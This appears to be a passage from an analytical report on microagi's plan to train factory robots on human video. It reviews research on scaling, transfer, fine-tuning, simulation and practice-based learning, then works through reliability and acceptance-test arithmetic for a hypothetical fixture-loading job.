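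The team also tried an extra stage between human video and fine-tuning, using recordings of people (50 hours) and robots (4 hours) doing similar tasks in matching scenes. A model trained on both the large video collection and this stage could learn a new task from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones. It succeeded in 88% of attempts at folding a shirt and 55% at unscrewing bottles. Versions that skipped either stage failed. This is encouraging for microagi because one robot demonstration takes minutes, but the human demonstrations showed the same task in a matching scene, which ordinary Shift footage doesn't do.

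Pretraining on human video also helped a very different robot, the Unitree G1, whose hands each have three fingers and seven joints. Its success rate on two tasks was more than 30 percentage points higher than without it. redalpine names Unitree as one of microagi's suppliers, so this may be the NVIDIA robot result most relevant to Atlas.

### What doubling the footage gains

A scaling law is a formula that relates the amount of training data to a model's performance. Zheng's team fitted one to its models' errors in predicting human hand movements:

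*L* = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(*D*)

This is a log-linear law, in which every doubling of the data *D* lowers the error *L* by the same amount. The paper defines *D* as hours, but the formula would then give a negative error at 20,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error. It gives sensible values if *D* is in thousands of hours.

Doubling *D* lowers the error by 0.003 × ln 2, or about 0.0021. An increase from 1,000 to 2,000 hours lowers the error from 0.0240 to 0.0219. If the law still holds at larger scales, an increase from 20,000 to 40,000 hours lowers it from 0.0150 to 0.0129. At Shift's American rate of $20 an hour, recording pay for the added hours costs $20,000 in the first case and $400,000 in the second.

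The formula would reach zero at about 3 million hours, so the line has to flatten before then. Zheng's team saw no flattening up to 20,000 hours and did not extrapolate. The robot's score rose by 0.41 over the same range, an average of about 0.09 per doubling of hours.

Dyna Robotics (2026), a Californian startup, has gone much further and trained a world-action model, DYNA-2, on over a million hours of human video. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, a newsletter article about the model, reports that after additional training on robot data, DYNA-2 scored 20% on 14 tasks with 1,000 hours of human video, 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million. The average gain was about three percentage points per doubling. The last tenfold increase added 8 points, compared with 17 for the one before it, although Dyna describes the improvement as smooth and without plateaus.

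### Physical Intelligence's test with 14 hours

Kareer's team tested whether a few hours of human video could teach an existing robot model something new. They started with Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which had already been trained on a large and varied collection of robot data. People wearing head and wrist cameras recorded three hours each of clearing a table, tidying a spice rack and tidying a dresser, and five hours of sorting eggs by color. The team fine-tuned π0.5 on this footage together with robot recordings of the most similar tasks, and compared the result with a version fine-tuned on the robot recordings alone.

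| Test | Robot data only | Robot data and human video |
|---|---|---|
| Spice rack in a new kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Dresser in a new bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table with new objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs by color | 57% | 78% |

In the egg task, the robot had already learned from its own data to pick up eggs and put them in cartons, but it placed the colors at random. It learned where each color belongs from the human video.

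Each result is based on 20 to 40 attempts, so chance could explain part of the smaller gains. The conditions were also favorable, because people repeated set tasks, kept their hands in view and filmed the spice rack and the dresser in the rooms where the robot would later work. By contrast, a cleaner from Shift records a stranger's kitchen that the customer's robot will never enter.

Kareer's team then repeated the experiment with versions of the robot model that had been pretrained on less varied robot data, or on none. Human video did not help when the model had no robot pretraining or only a quarter of the full variety, and on the dresser task it may have done harm until the variety exceeded half. The benefit grew as the pretraining data covered more scenes, tasks and types of robot. If this holds generally, Shift's recordings are most useful to laboratories that already have plenty of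 robot data.

### Natural video and standard methods

Li's team tested footage much more like Shift's. They took 532 videos of people cooking, which were not recorded for robot training, and trained a single robot arm on six tasks that included stacking, pouring and handling a book. The robot attempted each task in new surroundings and with new objects. When trained with the videos and 150 robot demonstrations per task, it succeeded in 41.7% of attempts, compared with 12.0% without the videos. The study took 3,480 robot trials, far more than most in this field.

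Three standard designs from earlier work achieved little with the same footage. They reached between 14.7% and 17.5%, and the uncertainty was wide enough that some may not have helped at all. These designs had worked on laboratory recordings in which people deliberately moved like robots. Cooks move faster and do different things, so Li's team built a network with separate input and output layers for human and robot data and shared layers in between.

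Differences between cameras could also cancel the benefit. In a test on picking up a spatula, a robot trained with human video whose scale badly mismatched its own images succeeded 25.0% of the time, about the same as with no human video (26.2%). Success roughly doubled after Li's team matched how large objects appeared in the human and robot images. Shift has changed its recording equipment several times, so its buyers need the lens measurements for every clip.

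The hand positions came from the camera on the cook's head and four or five others around the room. When the team estimated positions from the head camera alone, success fell to 24.7%, still twice the rate without human video. That figure is probably the better guide to results with a plain cap camera. microagi's depth cameras might recover some of the difference.

The advantage shrank as the robot got more data of its own:

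| Robot demonstrations per task | Robot data only | With cooking video |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 12.0% | 41.7% |
| 250 | 32.5% | 53.6% |
| 500 | 53.6% | 66.1% |

By interpolation, a robot trained without the video would need roughly 360 demonstrations to reach 41.7%, so the 28 hours of cooking video saved about 200 demonstrations per task. A factory that can easily record 500 demonstrations has less to gain from such video than one that has to stop production for each one.

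### Small gains and the right kind of variety

Yuan's team reported the weakest gains. They kept the robot data fixed and increased the human video from about 18 hours to 1,850. The vision-language-action model's success rate in simulated kitchen tasks rose from 38.3% (92 of 240 attempts) to 43.8% (105 of 240). The world-action model's success rate rose from 39.6% to 45.4%. Differences this small could be partly luck, although both models improved.

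The gain may have been small because more human video made the models better at predicting where a robot's wrist should go but did not consistently improve predictions of wrist rotation or finger movements. Yuan's team suspects that errors in the estimated hand positions and differences between human and robot hands caused this. Zheng's better results with fingers came from more than ten times as much video and a robot hand with 22 joints.

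Variety helped in several experiments. Li's robot learned more from 28 hours of natural cooking than from 145 hours of laboratory recordings with few different scenes. This gives some support to Kilic's emphasis on diversity, but Sun's results qualify it. Sun's team increased the footage either by adding hours to the 500 most common tasks or by adding rarer tasks until there were 6,000. The score for long tasks rose from 12.0 to 16.2 both ways, but this took 4,000 hours with the common tasks and 12,000 with the wider range, and precision fell as rare tasks were added. Sun and colleagues recommend covering common actions well before collecting unusual ones. Together with Li's result, this suggests that a laboratory should film common tasks in many different places before it adds rare ones.

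The table below sets the main results side by side. The tasks and scoring differ too much to rank the methods.

| Experiment | Human video | Tests | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 1,000 to 20,000 hours | Five two-handed tasks | 0.30 to 0.71, with partial credit |
| Kareer and colleagues | None to 14 hours | Four household tasks | Gains of 10 to 39 points |
| Li and colleagues | None to 28 hours | Six one-armed tasks | 12.0% to 41.7% |
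| Yuan and colleagues | 18 to 1,850 hours | Simulated kitchen tasks | 38.3% to 43.8%, and 39.6% to 45.4% |
| Sun and colleagues | None to 15,000 hours | Simulated benchmark | 3.15% to 9.45% |
| Dyna Robotics | 1,000 to 1 million hours | 14 tasks | 20% to 53% |

### Why a smaller error may not finish the job

Prediction error is easy to measure because it doesn't require a robot. Zheng's team found that it correlated closely with the robot's score, but they compared only five amounts of data, and there are good reasons to expect exceptions.

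The error is an average over every moment of a task, while success often depends on a few of them. Suppose a robot spends 95% of its time moving freely and 5% in contact with a part. More training lowers its squared error in free movement from 10 to 8 but raises it during contact from 4 to 9. The average error falls 17%, from 9.7 to about 8.1, even though the robot now drops more parts.

A prediction can also differ from the recording and still work. If the person lifted a box by its left edge and the robot lifts it by the right, the measured error is large even though the robot has completed the task.

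DYNA-2's results show that prediction error and task performance can be only loosely connected. gmagazine, a website that summarized Dyna's results, gives a formula in which the prediction error falls by 1.2% with each doubling of human video, or about 12% from 1,000 hours to a million. Over that range, the average score on the 14 tasks more than doubled. The score for turning a key in a lockbox stayed at 0% up to 100,000 hours, giving no sign that more video would help, but reached 90% at a million.

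### Teleoperation, handheld grippers and simulation

*HumanScale* (Ma, Bi et al., 2026) reports that DROID, a well-known public collection of robot data, has 350 hours of teleoperation, which 50 people took a year to collect. Build AI's Egocentric-100K has 100,405 hours of footage from 14,228 workers. Both average about seven hours per person, but Build AI didn't need a robot for each worker.

Ma's team trained one world-action model on 5,000 hours of human video and another on 5,000 hours of teleoperation, then fine-tuned both on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations. On tasks from the fine-tuning set, their prediction errors were close, at 0.0067 for the human-video model and 0.0071 for the teleoperation model. On 25 other tasks, the errors were 0.0204 and 0.0254, so the human-video model's was 20% lower. Adding more teleoperation data barely reduced the teleoperation model's error on those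 25 tasks.

This comparison measured only prediction error. Ma's team also ran trials on a real two-armed robot, where the model with human video succeeded in 90% of attempts with unfamiliar objects, but they compared it with a model that had no robot-related pretraining, which scored 0%. They did not report trials of the model pretrained on teleoperation. Matching the sources by hours also favored the human video, because people work faster. The 100-hour set of human video contained about 45,000 separate actions, compared with 8,000 in the robot data.

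*HumanNet* (2026) found a ratio less favorable to human video. A model adapted with 1,000 hours of human video matched one adapted with 100 hours of robot data, and did slightly better on some groups of tasks. At that ten-to-one ratio, footage from Shift at $20 an hour would be cheaper only if teleoperation cost more than $200 an hour. If the footage cost $6 an hour, the threshold would be $60.

How well human video substitutes for robot data may depend on the task. For two of Kareer's four tasks, egg sorting and the dresser, human video worked nearly as well as a similar amount of data from the robot itself. For clearing the table, the robot's own data was much better, and human video was about as useful as data from a different type of robot.

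*HumanEgo* (2026) reports that training on minutes of human video and no robot data gave an average success rate of 92.5% on four tasks, 41 points higher than the same amount of time spent on teleoperation. But precision leveled off at about 1 cm, and success dropped sharply when estimates from one camera replaced the stereo hand tracking in Aria glasses.

All these experiments used some robot data or a narrow set of tasks, and Sun's team tested how much the robot data could be reduced. They taught a robot to fold cloth using 500 human demonstrations of the same job. With 100 robot demonstrations, it succeeded in 80% of attempts under familiar conditions. With only 20, the human demonstrations could no longer make up for the missing robot data. Pretraining on a broad collection of human video and about 90 hours of other robot data brought the success rate back to 80% with the same 20 robot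 demonstrations.

Handheld grippers are a compromise between video and teleoperation. A person works with a device shaped like a robot's gripper, which records its position and how far it is open. These recordings match what the robot can do much more closely than video of bare hands does, but the device gets in the way of ordinary work, such as scrubbing a bath, which would be very hard with a gripper in each hand.

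The best-known results with worn or handheld equipment come from the robotics company Generalist. According to its *GEN-1*, the base versions of the GEN-0 and GEN-1 models were trained on data from low-cost devices worn by people, with no robot data. GEN-1 was trained on over 500,000 hours of recordings and needs about one hour of robot data for each new task, according to Remix Reality's *GEN-1 Foundation Model Boosts Robot Reliability and Speed* (2026). It reached success rates of up to 99% on some tasks. The Robot Report noted that Generalist had conceded its previous model was "not sufficient to be used in commercial settings". Generalist says the later GEN-1.5 can learn a new task from as little as 12 seconds of demonstration.

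These rates are far higher than most others in this field, but they don't show that recording with grippers works better than recording with cameras. Generalist also had more data than any of the academic teams, used trial-and-error training and chose its own tasks. A fair comparison would record the same people doing the same work with both kinds of equipment.

Simulation is the cheapest source of training data once somebody has built the simulated world. A robot can practice a million times overnight without breaking anything, and the software records the exact position of every object. But Li's team says it is hard to define success, get the robot to discover useful movements and carry skills over to real machines. Cloth, cables and liquids are especially hard to simulate. Simulation can be combined with human footage, as in an experiment by Bao's team in which a robot copied a person's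 movements and then practiced in simulation.

### From housework to factory work

microagi's reasoning depends on several kinds of transfer, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Transfer from people to robots is well established. Zheng, Kareer and Li all measured it on real robots, using different hardware and training methods. The size of the gain varies a lot.

Evidence on transfer between tasks is more mixed. Li's cooking videos raised success at the book task from 0% to 23%, although cooking rarely involves shelving or moving books. Ma's team found lower prediction errors on tasks outside the fine-tuning set, but Sun's team found that adding human video for some tasks helped certain robot skills and hurt others. Adding more housework footage could therefore make a factory robot worse at a precise job, which only a test on that job would reveal.

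Researchers have also measured transfer between settings, though mostly between one home or tabletop and another. Sun's team had a robot put objects into a basket. Trained on robot data alone, it succeeded in 60% of attempts in the familiar setting and none in a new one. Adding human demonstrations from the new setting raised its success there to 20%. When the objects were new instead, human demonstrations raised success from 10% to 60%. Both the setting and the objects differ between a kitchen and an assembly line, whereas these tests changed one at a time.

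None of these teams trained one model on footage of homes and another on footage of factories, then compared them on a factory job. NVIDIA's result can't show which footage works better either. Its scaling law is good evidence for collecting footage of varied work but weak evidence for collecting footage of chores, because homes made up only 9.5% of its video, or about 2,000 hours. Retail made up 20.1%, repair services 11.5%, and construction and hardware 7.7%.

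Footage of housework probably helps most with factory jobs that consist of reaching, grasping and putting down, such as packing boxes or sorting parts. Clearing a table involves many of the same movements as emptying a crate. Yuan's finding on wrist positions fits this, as does the 1 cm limit in *HumanEgo*. Such footage probably helps less with plugging in connectors or starting threads, which people rarely do during housework. Footage of repair shops or factories should be more useful for those jobs.

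A laboratory could compare home and factory footage directly with a fairly simple test. It would train three copies of one model on 5,000 hours of footage each, using home footage for one, factory footage for another and a mixture for the third. It would then fine-tune all three on the same robot demonstrations and run them on the same production task. If the true success rates of two copies were 60% and 80%, about 80 trials per copy would usually be enough to show the difference. Telling 80% from 85% would take about 900 trials per copy.

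### microagi's own results

The Next Web and Tech.eu both interviewed Kilic in July 2026, and neither article gives a success rate, a number of trials or a comparison for a robot that microagi trained. Kilic told Tech.eu that robots are still slower than people at many tasks, though he expects that to change. He also said the company had demonstrated its technology to research laboratories, customers and robotics partners before the funding round. Outsiders can't tell from a private demonstration how often the robot failed or how well it would have worked without Shift's footage.

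The company has Shift's footage of homes and Atlas's access to factories, so it is unusually well placed to measure how household footage affects a robot's factory work. It could train a robot with and without that footage, test both versions on a factory task, and count every failure. Even one such test would be better evidence of whether the footage helps than another million hours of video.

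## Fitting the model to one job in one factory

At the start of an Atlas project, microagi's engineers visit the plant, record the work and tell the customer what a robot could do there. If the project goes ahead, they build a copy of the workstation in Munich, train a robot on it and move the robot to the production line. The most detailed account of these stages comes from redalpine, an investor in microagi, and most other information comes from microagi's executives. In July 2026 the first customer was still preparing to install robots, so the last stage was largely a plan.

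Suppose a maker of car parts wants a robot to load a testing machine. A worker now takes a cast aluminum housing from a bin, turns it the right way up and pushes it onto two pins in a fixture, with half a millimeter of clearance. The housings come in four versions and lie in a loose pile. The machine needs one every 18 seconds, or 1,500 in a shift with seven and a half hours of running time. These figures and the later ones for this job are assumptions.

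### The scoping study

The engineers record the process because people rarely do a job exactly as the written instructions describe it. For example, a worker may tap each housing against the bin to shake off metal chips, and a robot that skipped this step would soon jam the fixture.

Ten hours of recording would show 2,000 housings. If two housings wedge together once in 50 picks, the engineers would see about 40 examples. But they would have a 67% chance of missing a problem that affects one housing in 5,000, even though it would come up three times in two weeks of production. Asking the workers about such problems takes much less time than filming until they occur.

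microagi then tells the customer what a robot can do now, which hardware would suit the job, what it would cost and what won't work yet. redalpine considers an early "no" part of the service. microagi has a reason to be candid, since it earns rent only if the robot works. It also needs its first successful installations, which could tempt it to accept jobs that are too hard.

### Written programs and learned models

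A conventional program is usually the better choice if parts always arrive in the same position and the job won't change for years. If the supplier could deliver the housings in trays with a slot for each one, an ordinary robot arm could load the fixture quickly without AI. The customer should find out what the trays would cost before it pays for anything else.

Learned models are more useful when a task varies too much to program. Ultra, whose robots pack online orders in American warehouses, says conventional automation could not handle the varied items, soft packaging and differences in workflow (Physical Intelligence, 2026). With a Physical Intelligence model, one of its robots packed orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy.

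The housings fall between these cases. Existing bin-picking systems compare a 3D camera image with the part's design drawing and calculate where to grip. They work well on rigid parts of known shape, but shiny metal can spoil the depth image and wedged parts are hard to separate. The factory could also combine the two approaches at one workstation, with a learned model to pick up and turn the housing and a written program to push it onto the pins. Design World (2025) reports that roboticists are hotly debating whether to collect more data or rely on "good old-fashioned engineering".

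For this job, the combination would probably be the safest choice, because half a millimeter is far finer than the precision robots have learned from human video. A learned model for the whole job makes more sense if, as this example assumes, the factory introduces new versions every few months, each with its pins in a different place.

### Choosing the robot

microagi often buys robots from Unitree and UBTech, both known for humanoids. A humanoid can walk between workstations and fits into spaces designed for people. Its hands and cameras can also be closer to those of the recorded worker, so less is lost in retargeting. Torka, in *BMW Group to deploy humanoid robots in production in Germany*, reports that BMW completed a pilot with humanoids in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and chose Leipzig for its first in Germany. The pilots show that a large manufacturer is interested, but not that a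 humanoid does the work better than an arm.

Loading one fixture from one bin requires no walking, so the example uses a single fixed arm with a two-fingered gripper. A fixed arm doesn't have to balance, needs no battery, can return to the same position within a tenth of a millimeter, and is much easier to fence off than a humanoid. A humanoid would make more sense if the robot also had to fetch full bins from another hall.

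Choosing an industrial arm no longer rules out using a general model. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a model that folded T-shirts with two UR5e industrial arms, although its training data had no examples of those arms folding laundry. The model succeeded about as often as expert teleoperators who had an average of 375 hours of teleoperation experience but were trying the task on the UR5e for the first time.

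### Choosing the base model

Some of the newest models are available only over the internet. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets developers upload recordings, fine-tune a model on the company's computers and run it remotely. The robot maker Almond used it to train a robot to remove rough edges from metal spacers, and had a working model after four days. But some early users had trouble with their network connections. A factory would also have to send its recordings to an outside company, which may conflict with microagi's promise to protect customers' data.

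A downloaded model can run on a computer next to the robot. Physical Intelligence released its first model, π0, for download in February 2025, warning that it "may or may not work for you". *Flex-π* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer option, a world-action model, and reports that it did up to two to six times as well as the strongest alternatives on precise two-armed tasks and ran faster than Physical Intelligence's π0.5.

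Because published scores can't show which model will load housings best, microagi could fine-tune each candidate on the same 100 demonstrations and give each one 50 attempts. Fifty attempts would usually be enough to distinguish a 90% success rate from 70%, but not 85% from 80%.

redalpine says microagi can replace the model or the robot as better ones appear. Replacing the model is fairly easy because the old recordings can train the new one, though the robot needs to go through its tests again. A new arm causes more trouble, since the joint positions and camera views in the old recordings no longer match.

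### How many demonstrations a new job needs

Footage of workers is cheap, but teleoperated demonstrations with this gripper occupy a robot and an operator, so the number of demonstrations needed strongly affects a project's cost.

When it released π0, Physical Intelligence said that 1 to 20 hours of robot data had been enough to fine-tune the model for various tasks. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) used 1 to 10 hours per task for a later model. Both models had been pretrained mainly on robot data. If one demonstration with a housing takes 30 seconds, including the return to the starting position, 1 to 10 hours would be 120 to 1,200 demonstrations.

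Training on human video can reduce the number of robot demonstrations needed. The table compares success rates with and without a broad collection of human recordings, for the same number of robot demonstrations.

| Experiment | Task | Robot demonstrations per task | Without the human recordings | With them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Prakash and colleagues | Six one-armed tasks | 150 | 12.0% | 41.7% |
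| Li, Wang and colleagues | Four tasks with touch sensors | 50 | 22.5% | 57.5% |
| Sun and colleagues | Folding cloth | 20 | Below 80% | 80% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Folding a shirt | 1 | Failed | 88% |

Sun's and Zheng's robots also learned from human demonstrations of the same task. Atlas could record such demonstrations on the customer's line, where a single shift would provide 1,500. Sun's pretraining also included other robot data, so human video doesn't account for all of the results.

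*IronMind* (2026), from the carmaker XPENG's robotics unit, reports a larger but less regular gain. On six tasks with unfamiliar objects or instructions, a robot succeeded in 5.0% of attempts without pretraining, at most 11.7% after pretraining on up to 5,000 hours of combined human video and robot data, and 55.0% after 10,000 hours. A developer who ran only the smaller trials might have given up too early. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) also found that pretraining on human video reduced the robot data needed for a new task, and that variety mattered as well as hours.

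None of these tasks involved pushing a metal part onto pins. For the housings, 200 demonstrations would be a reasonable start, with 50 for each version. An operator could record all 200 in about 1 hour and 40 minutes, so it would be easy to add more if the first results were poor.

### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning trains the network on the new recordings using the same procedure as pretraining. Engineers keep perhaps 20 of the 200 demonstrations out of training. If the error on those 20 starts to rise while the error on the other 180 keeps falling, the network is memorizing the demonstrations and training should stop.

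The software can adjust every number in the network or leave the original numbers alone and add a small correction. In a common version of the second method, each large table of numbers *W* becomes

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

where *B* and *A* are much smaller tables and only they change. If *W* has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it contains about 4.2 million numbers. With 16 columns in *B* and 16 rows in *A*, the two together have 65,536, or 1.6% as many. This needs less computing and makes it easy to restore the original model. Adjusting every number gives the network more freedom to learn movements unlike any in its pretraining.

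Either method can damage skills the robot already has. Suppose the factory introduces a fifth version of the housing and engineers continue training on that version alone. The training no longer penalizes mistakes on the other four, so the robot may start gripping them in the wrong place. The engineers can prevent most of this by including the old recordings in every training run and testing all five versions afterwards.

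Repeated fine-tuning can also make a model drift. In *π∗0.6*, a paper from Physical Intelligence, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) therefore started each round from the pretrained model and trained it on all the data collected for the task so far. This takes more computing than continuing from the latest version, but mistakes from one round don't carry over into the next.

A customer's recordings can help more when they are used in pretraining than when they are used only for fine-tuning. Weave, a company whose robots fold laundry, let Physical Intelligence use its data in pretraining a general model. The resulting model had 42% fewer missed grasps and 50% fewer human interventions than one that used Weave's data only for fine-tuning. An Atlas customer that keeps its recordings out of shared models would give up that benefit unless microagi did a separate, much more expensive training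 run for it.

### Multiplying cases in simulation

Atlas also uses simulation to create additional situations from the factory recordings, both for training and for testing, according to Chowdhry. A common method starts with a demonstration and moves the object. The software keeps the gripper in the same position relative to the housing by computing

*G*_new = *P*_new *P*_old⁻¹ *G*_old

where *P* is the position and orientation of the housing and *G* is that of the gripper.

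For example, a housing lies 40 cm along the bin and 10 cm across it, and the operator grips it 2 cm further along, at (42, 10). In the simulated case, the housing lies at (30, 25) and has turned 90 degrees counterclockwise. The grip point turns with it and moves to (30, 27). The simulator then runs the whole movement and checks whether the housing ends up on the pins.

With 50 new positions for each of the 200 demonstrations, the simulator would run 10,000 attempts. If 60% succeeded, the robot would gain 6,000 examples. The software can also vary the lighting, the color of the metal and the camera position, so the robot learns to ignore those differences. But all 6,000 examples would come from the same 200 demonstrations, so a trick that no operator used would still be missing.

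Simulated contact is less reliable. If the housing slides onto the pins more easily in the simulator than in reality, the robot will push too gently in every example, and more examples won't help. Two researchers from Physical Intelligence argue in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that simulated data alone cannot prepare a model for the real world. For the housings, simulation would be most useful for covering different lighting and positions in the bin, while the last few millimeters would need real attempts.

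### Learning from failures

The failures that microagi includes in its workshop training need careful handling, because a network trained to imitate every recording will also imitate the failures. Physical Intelligence makes the same point about training a robot on its own attempts.

One solution is for an operator to start with two housings wedged together, or with one tilted on the pins, and demonstrate how to fix it. Another is to label the recordings. *π0.7* (2026) describes a model trained on good and bad attempts, with labels for speed, mistakes and quality on a scale of 1 to 5. When the robot works, the software gives the model the labels for quality 5 and no mistakes. Versions trained without the labels, or without earlier robots' attempts, did worse.

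A robot can also practice and learn which of its own actions helped, a method called reinforcement learning. Amin's team developed a version called Recap:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes takes over by teleoperation to correct a mistake.
2. A second network learns to estimate how far the robot is from finishing. Its estimate *V* is minus the number of steps still needed, with a large penalty for failure.
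3. The software calculates how much each stretch of movement helped. For *N* steps in the middle of an attempt, this "advantage" is *A* = *V*_after − *V*_before − *N*.
4. The robot model trains on all the data, with each movement labeled "positive" if its advantage is above a threshold and "negative" if it isn't. Human corrections always count as positive. Afterwards, the software asks the robot for positive movements only.

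Suppose a robot running at 50 steps a second needs another 400 steps to load a housing. One second later it needs 320, so the advantage is −320 + 400 − 50 = 30. It has made 80 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps. If it instead drops the housing during that second and needs 460, the advantage is −460 + 400 − 50 = −110. The robot can therefore learn from the good parts of a failed attempt.

With Recap, the robot more than doubled its output per hour at making espresso and at folding varied laundry, and roughly halved its failures. It succeeded in more than 90% of attempts on every main task except the varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. The comparison model had already learned each task from demonstrations, so the gains came from practice and corrections.

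Xu's team, also at Physical Intelligence, developed a faster method for the most precise part of a task. They leave the large model unchanged and train a small network to adjust its movements. The small network receives an "RL token", a compressed summary of what the large model has computed. It is small enough to learn while the robot is practicing.

| Method | Task | Practice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
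| Recap | Folding T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300 attempts | 50% more items per hour |
| Recap | Assembling cardboard boxes | Two rounds of 960 attempts, 360 of them with human corrections | Twice as many boxes per hour |
| Recap | Folding a shirt with the collar up | Two rounds of 600 attempts | 97% success |
| RL token | Driving a small screw | At most about 5 hours of robot data | Success on the hardest step rose from 20% to 65% |
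| RL token | Plugging in a network cable | 15 minutes of robot data | Median time for the hardest step fell from 4.6 to 1.3 seconds |

Box assembly is the closest of these to a factory job, and it needed the most practice. Output fell after the first round before it doubled. If each attempt took five minutes, the 1,920 attempts would have taken one robot 160 hours.

The cable result is the most encouraging one for loading the fixture. According to Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), the session took two hours, mostly because of resets and other delays. Half of the trained robot's attempts were faster than any human operator's demonstration. The robot had also learned to press and wiggle a plug when it caught, which no operator had shown it. But the robot started these trials just before the difficult step. Its success rate was lower when it had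 to do the whole screw or cable-tie task, because mistakes in picking things up carried over into later steps.

By April 2026, the π0.7 model could, without extra training for each task, match the robots that had practiced with Recap. But π0.7 had learned from those robots' attempts at the same tasks, so its success doesn't make practice unnecessary for a new factory job.

### Why the last few percent take so long

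Suppose the robot loads 92% of the housings correctly after fine-tuning, which would mean 120 failures per shift. A practice round of 600 attempts, at 30 seconds each, takes five hours and produces about 48 failures to learn from. If every round halved the failure rate, two rounds would bring it down to 2%, or 30 failures per shift, and seven rounds would bring it below one failure per shift.

The later rounds would also need far more attempts. At a failure rate of 0.5%, the robot would have to load 9,600 housings to fail 48 times, which would take 80 hours in the workshop. The production line handles that many in less than seven shifts. This supports redalpine's argument for collecting data on the customer's own line.

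Engineers can speed up practice by staging failures, for example by starting 100 attempts with wedged housings. They can stage only problems they already know about, which is another reason to talk to the workers during the scoping study.

### From the workshop to the line

Building a copy of the workstation lets microagi train a robot without stopping production, and a dropped housing costs almost nothing. But the copy will never match the real workstation exactly. If the camera on the line points one degree away from where it pointed in Munich, a housing 80 cm away appears 14 mm from its true position. Engineers can measure the error with a printed marker and correct it, but they have to repeat the check whenever somebody bumps the camera.

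Lighting can cause failures that come and go. Sunlight from a factory window may put a bright reflection on the aluminum for an hour each morning, and the robot may mistake it for an edge. Training the model on thousands of simulated lighting conditions would help, but a cover over the bin with its own lamp may solve the problem in an afternoon.

The parts can differ too. If microagi trains with 200 sample housings, the robot will handle each one many times, which rubs off the oil and the rough edges. New castings will be slippery and may catch on the pins, so the factory should keep sending fresh castings, including rejects.

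Even with good preparation, microagi should plan to record more demonstrations after the robot arrives. Fifty on the real line would take an operator about 25 minutes and would include the actual light, bin and castings. The engineers can then do what Physical Intelligence's customers do and use each failure to decide what to record next. For example, if the robot drops housings only when it picks them from the bottom of the bin, 20 demonstrations there will help more than another 200 from the top.

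## Testing the robot and keeping it running on the line

A robot that works in microagi's workshop may still be too slow or too unreliable for a production line. A buyer can judge it by success rate, cycle time, interventions per shift, uptime and damage. microagi earns rent only if the robot works, so the contract has to define "works" in numbers. It should cover all five measures, because any one of them can look good while the line loses output.

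### Five measures of a working robot

The success rate is the share of attempts that the robot completes without human help. The contract has to specify whether an attempt counts as a success if the robot drops a housing, picks it up again and loads it correctly. For the factory's purposes, such an attempt should usually count, provided the robot stays within its cycle time.

An average cycle time can hide long delays. If a robot loads 19 housings in 16 seconds each and takes 56 seconds for the twentieth, it averages the 18 seconds that the testing machine allows. But the machine stands idle for 38 seconds before the last housing arrives, unless a few others are already queued.

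An intervention is any occasion when a person clears a jam, restarts the robot or steers it remotely. Published autonomy figures often lack a clear definition, including the 96.4% for Ultra's packing robot. If that is a share of time, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. If it is a share of orders, they helped with about one order in 28, which could have taken much more or less time than that.

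Uptime is the share of planned working time in which the robot is ready to work. *Formic raises $50M to move factory robots beyond single tasks* (Dina, 2026) reports that Formic, a Chicago company that rents robots to American factories, claims 99.6% uptime over more than 750,000 hours of production. That is about two minutes of downtime in an eight-hour shift. The Next Web has not verified the figure, which comes from robots that do specific tasks such as stacking pallets and packing cases. The figure is still a useful benchmark for microagi's customers, who could rent such a robot instead if their job is simple enough.

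Damage should be counted separately because some failures have much worse consequences than others. A dropped housing goes back into the bin, but a bent pin stops the testing machine until somebody replaces the pin.

Factories often combine several of these measures into one number, called overall equipment effectiveness:

effectiveness = availability × speed × quality

Suppose the robot is available 96% of the time, takes 19 seconds per housing instead of 18, and loads 99.5% of the housings correctly. Its effectiveness is 0.96 × 18/19 × 0.995, or about 90.5%. It would load about 1,357 of the 1,500 housings that the machine needs per shift, although none of the three figures looks alarming. In October 2026 AGIBOT (2026), a robot maker in Shanghai, proposed its own framework, Worken, for measuring robots' productive work. But the older formula lets a factory compare the robot with its other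 machines.

### How small failure rates add up

A robot with a 60-second cycle completes 480 cycles in an eight-hour shift. At a 95% success rate, it fails 24 times per shift, or once every 20 minutes. If each failure takes ten minutes to clear, clearing them takes half of one worker's shift. At 99%, the robot fails about five times per shift, and at 99.9%, about once every two shifts.

In a task with many steps, a robot must be far more reliable at each step than over the whole task. If it completes each of ten steps 99% of the time, it completes the whole task only about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). To complete the whole task 99.9% of the time, it must complete each step about 99.99% of the time.

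Retrying can close much of this gap. If the robot notices that a step has failed and tries again with the same 99% chance, the success rate for that step rises to

0.99 + 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.9999

and the ten-step task reaches 99.9%. This works only if the robot detects the failure and the part is still undamaged and within reach. A housing that slips back into the bin is easy to retry. One that sits crookedly on the pins is not, because a second push could bend them.

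### How long an acceptance test has to run

An acceptance test is a trial that the robot has to pass before the customer starts paying for it. If the robot fails at a rate *p* and its attempts are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* attempts without a failure, the customer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

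A robot must complete about 3,000 cycles without a failure to support a success rate of 99.9%. At 60 seconds per cycle, that takes 50 hours. The housings have an 18-second cycle, so the test would take 15 hours, or two shifts.

This is a harsh test for the seller. A robot with a true success rate of 99.9% has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 cycles without a failure. To pass nine times out of ten, a robot would have to average less than one failure per 28,000 cycles. A longer test that allows a few failures gives the buyer the same confidence and rejects fewer good robots.

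| Failures allowed | Cycles needed to support 99.9% | Hours at 60 seconds per cycle | Hours at 18 seconds per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 50 | 15 |
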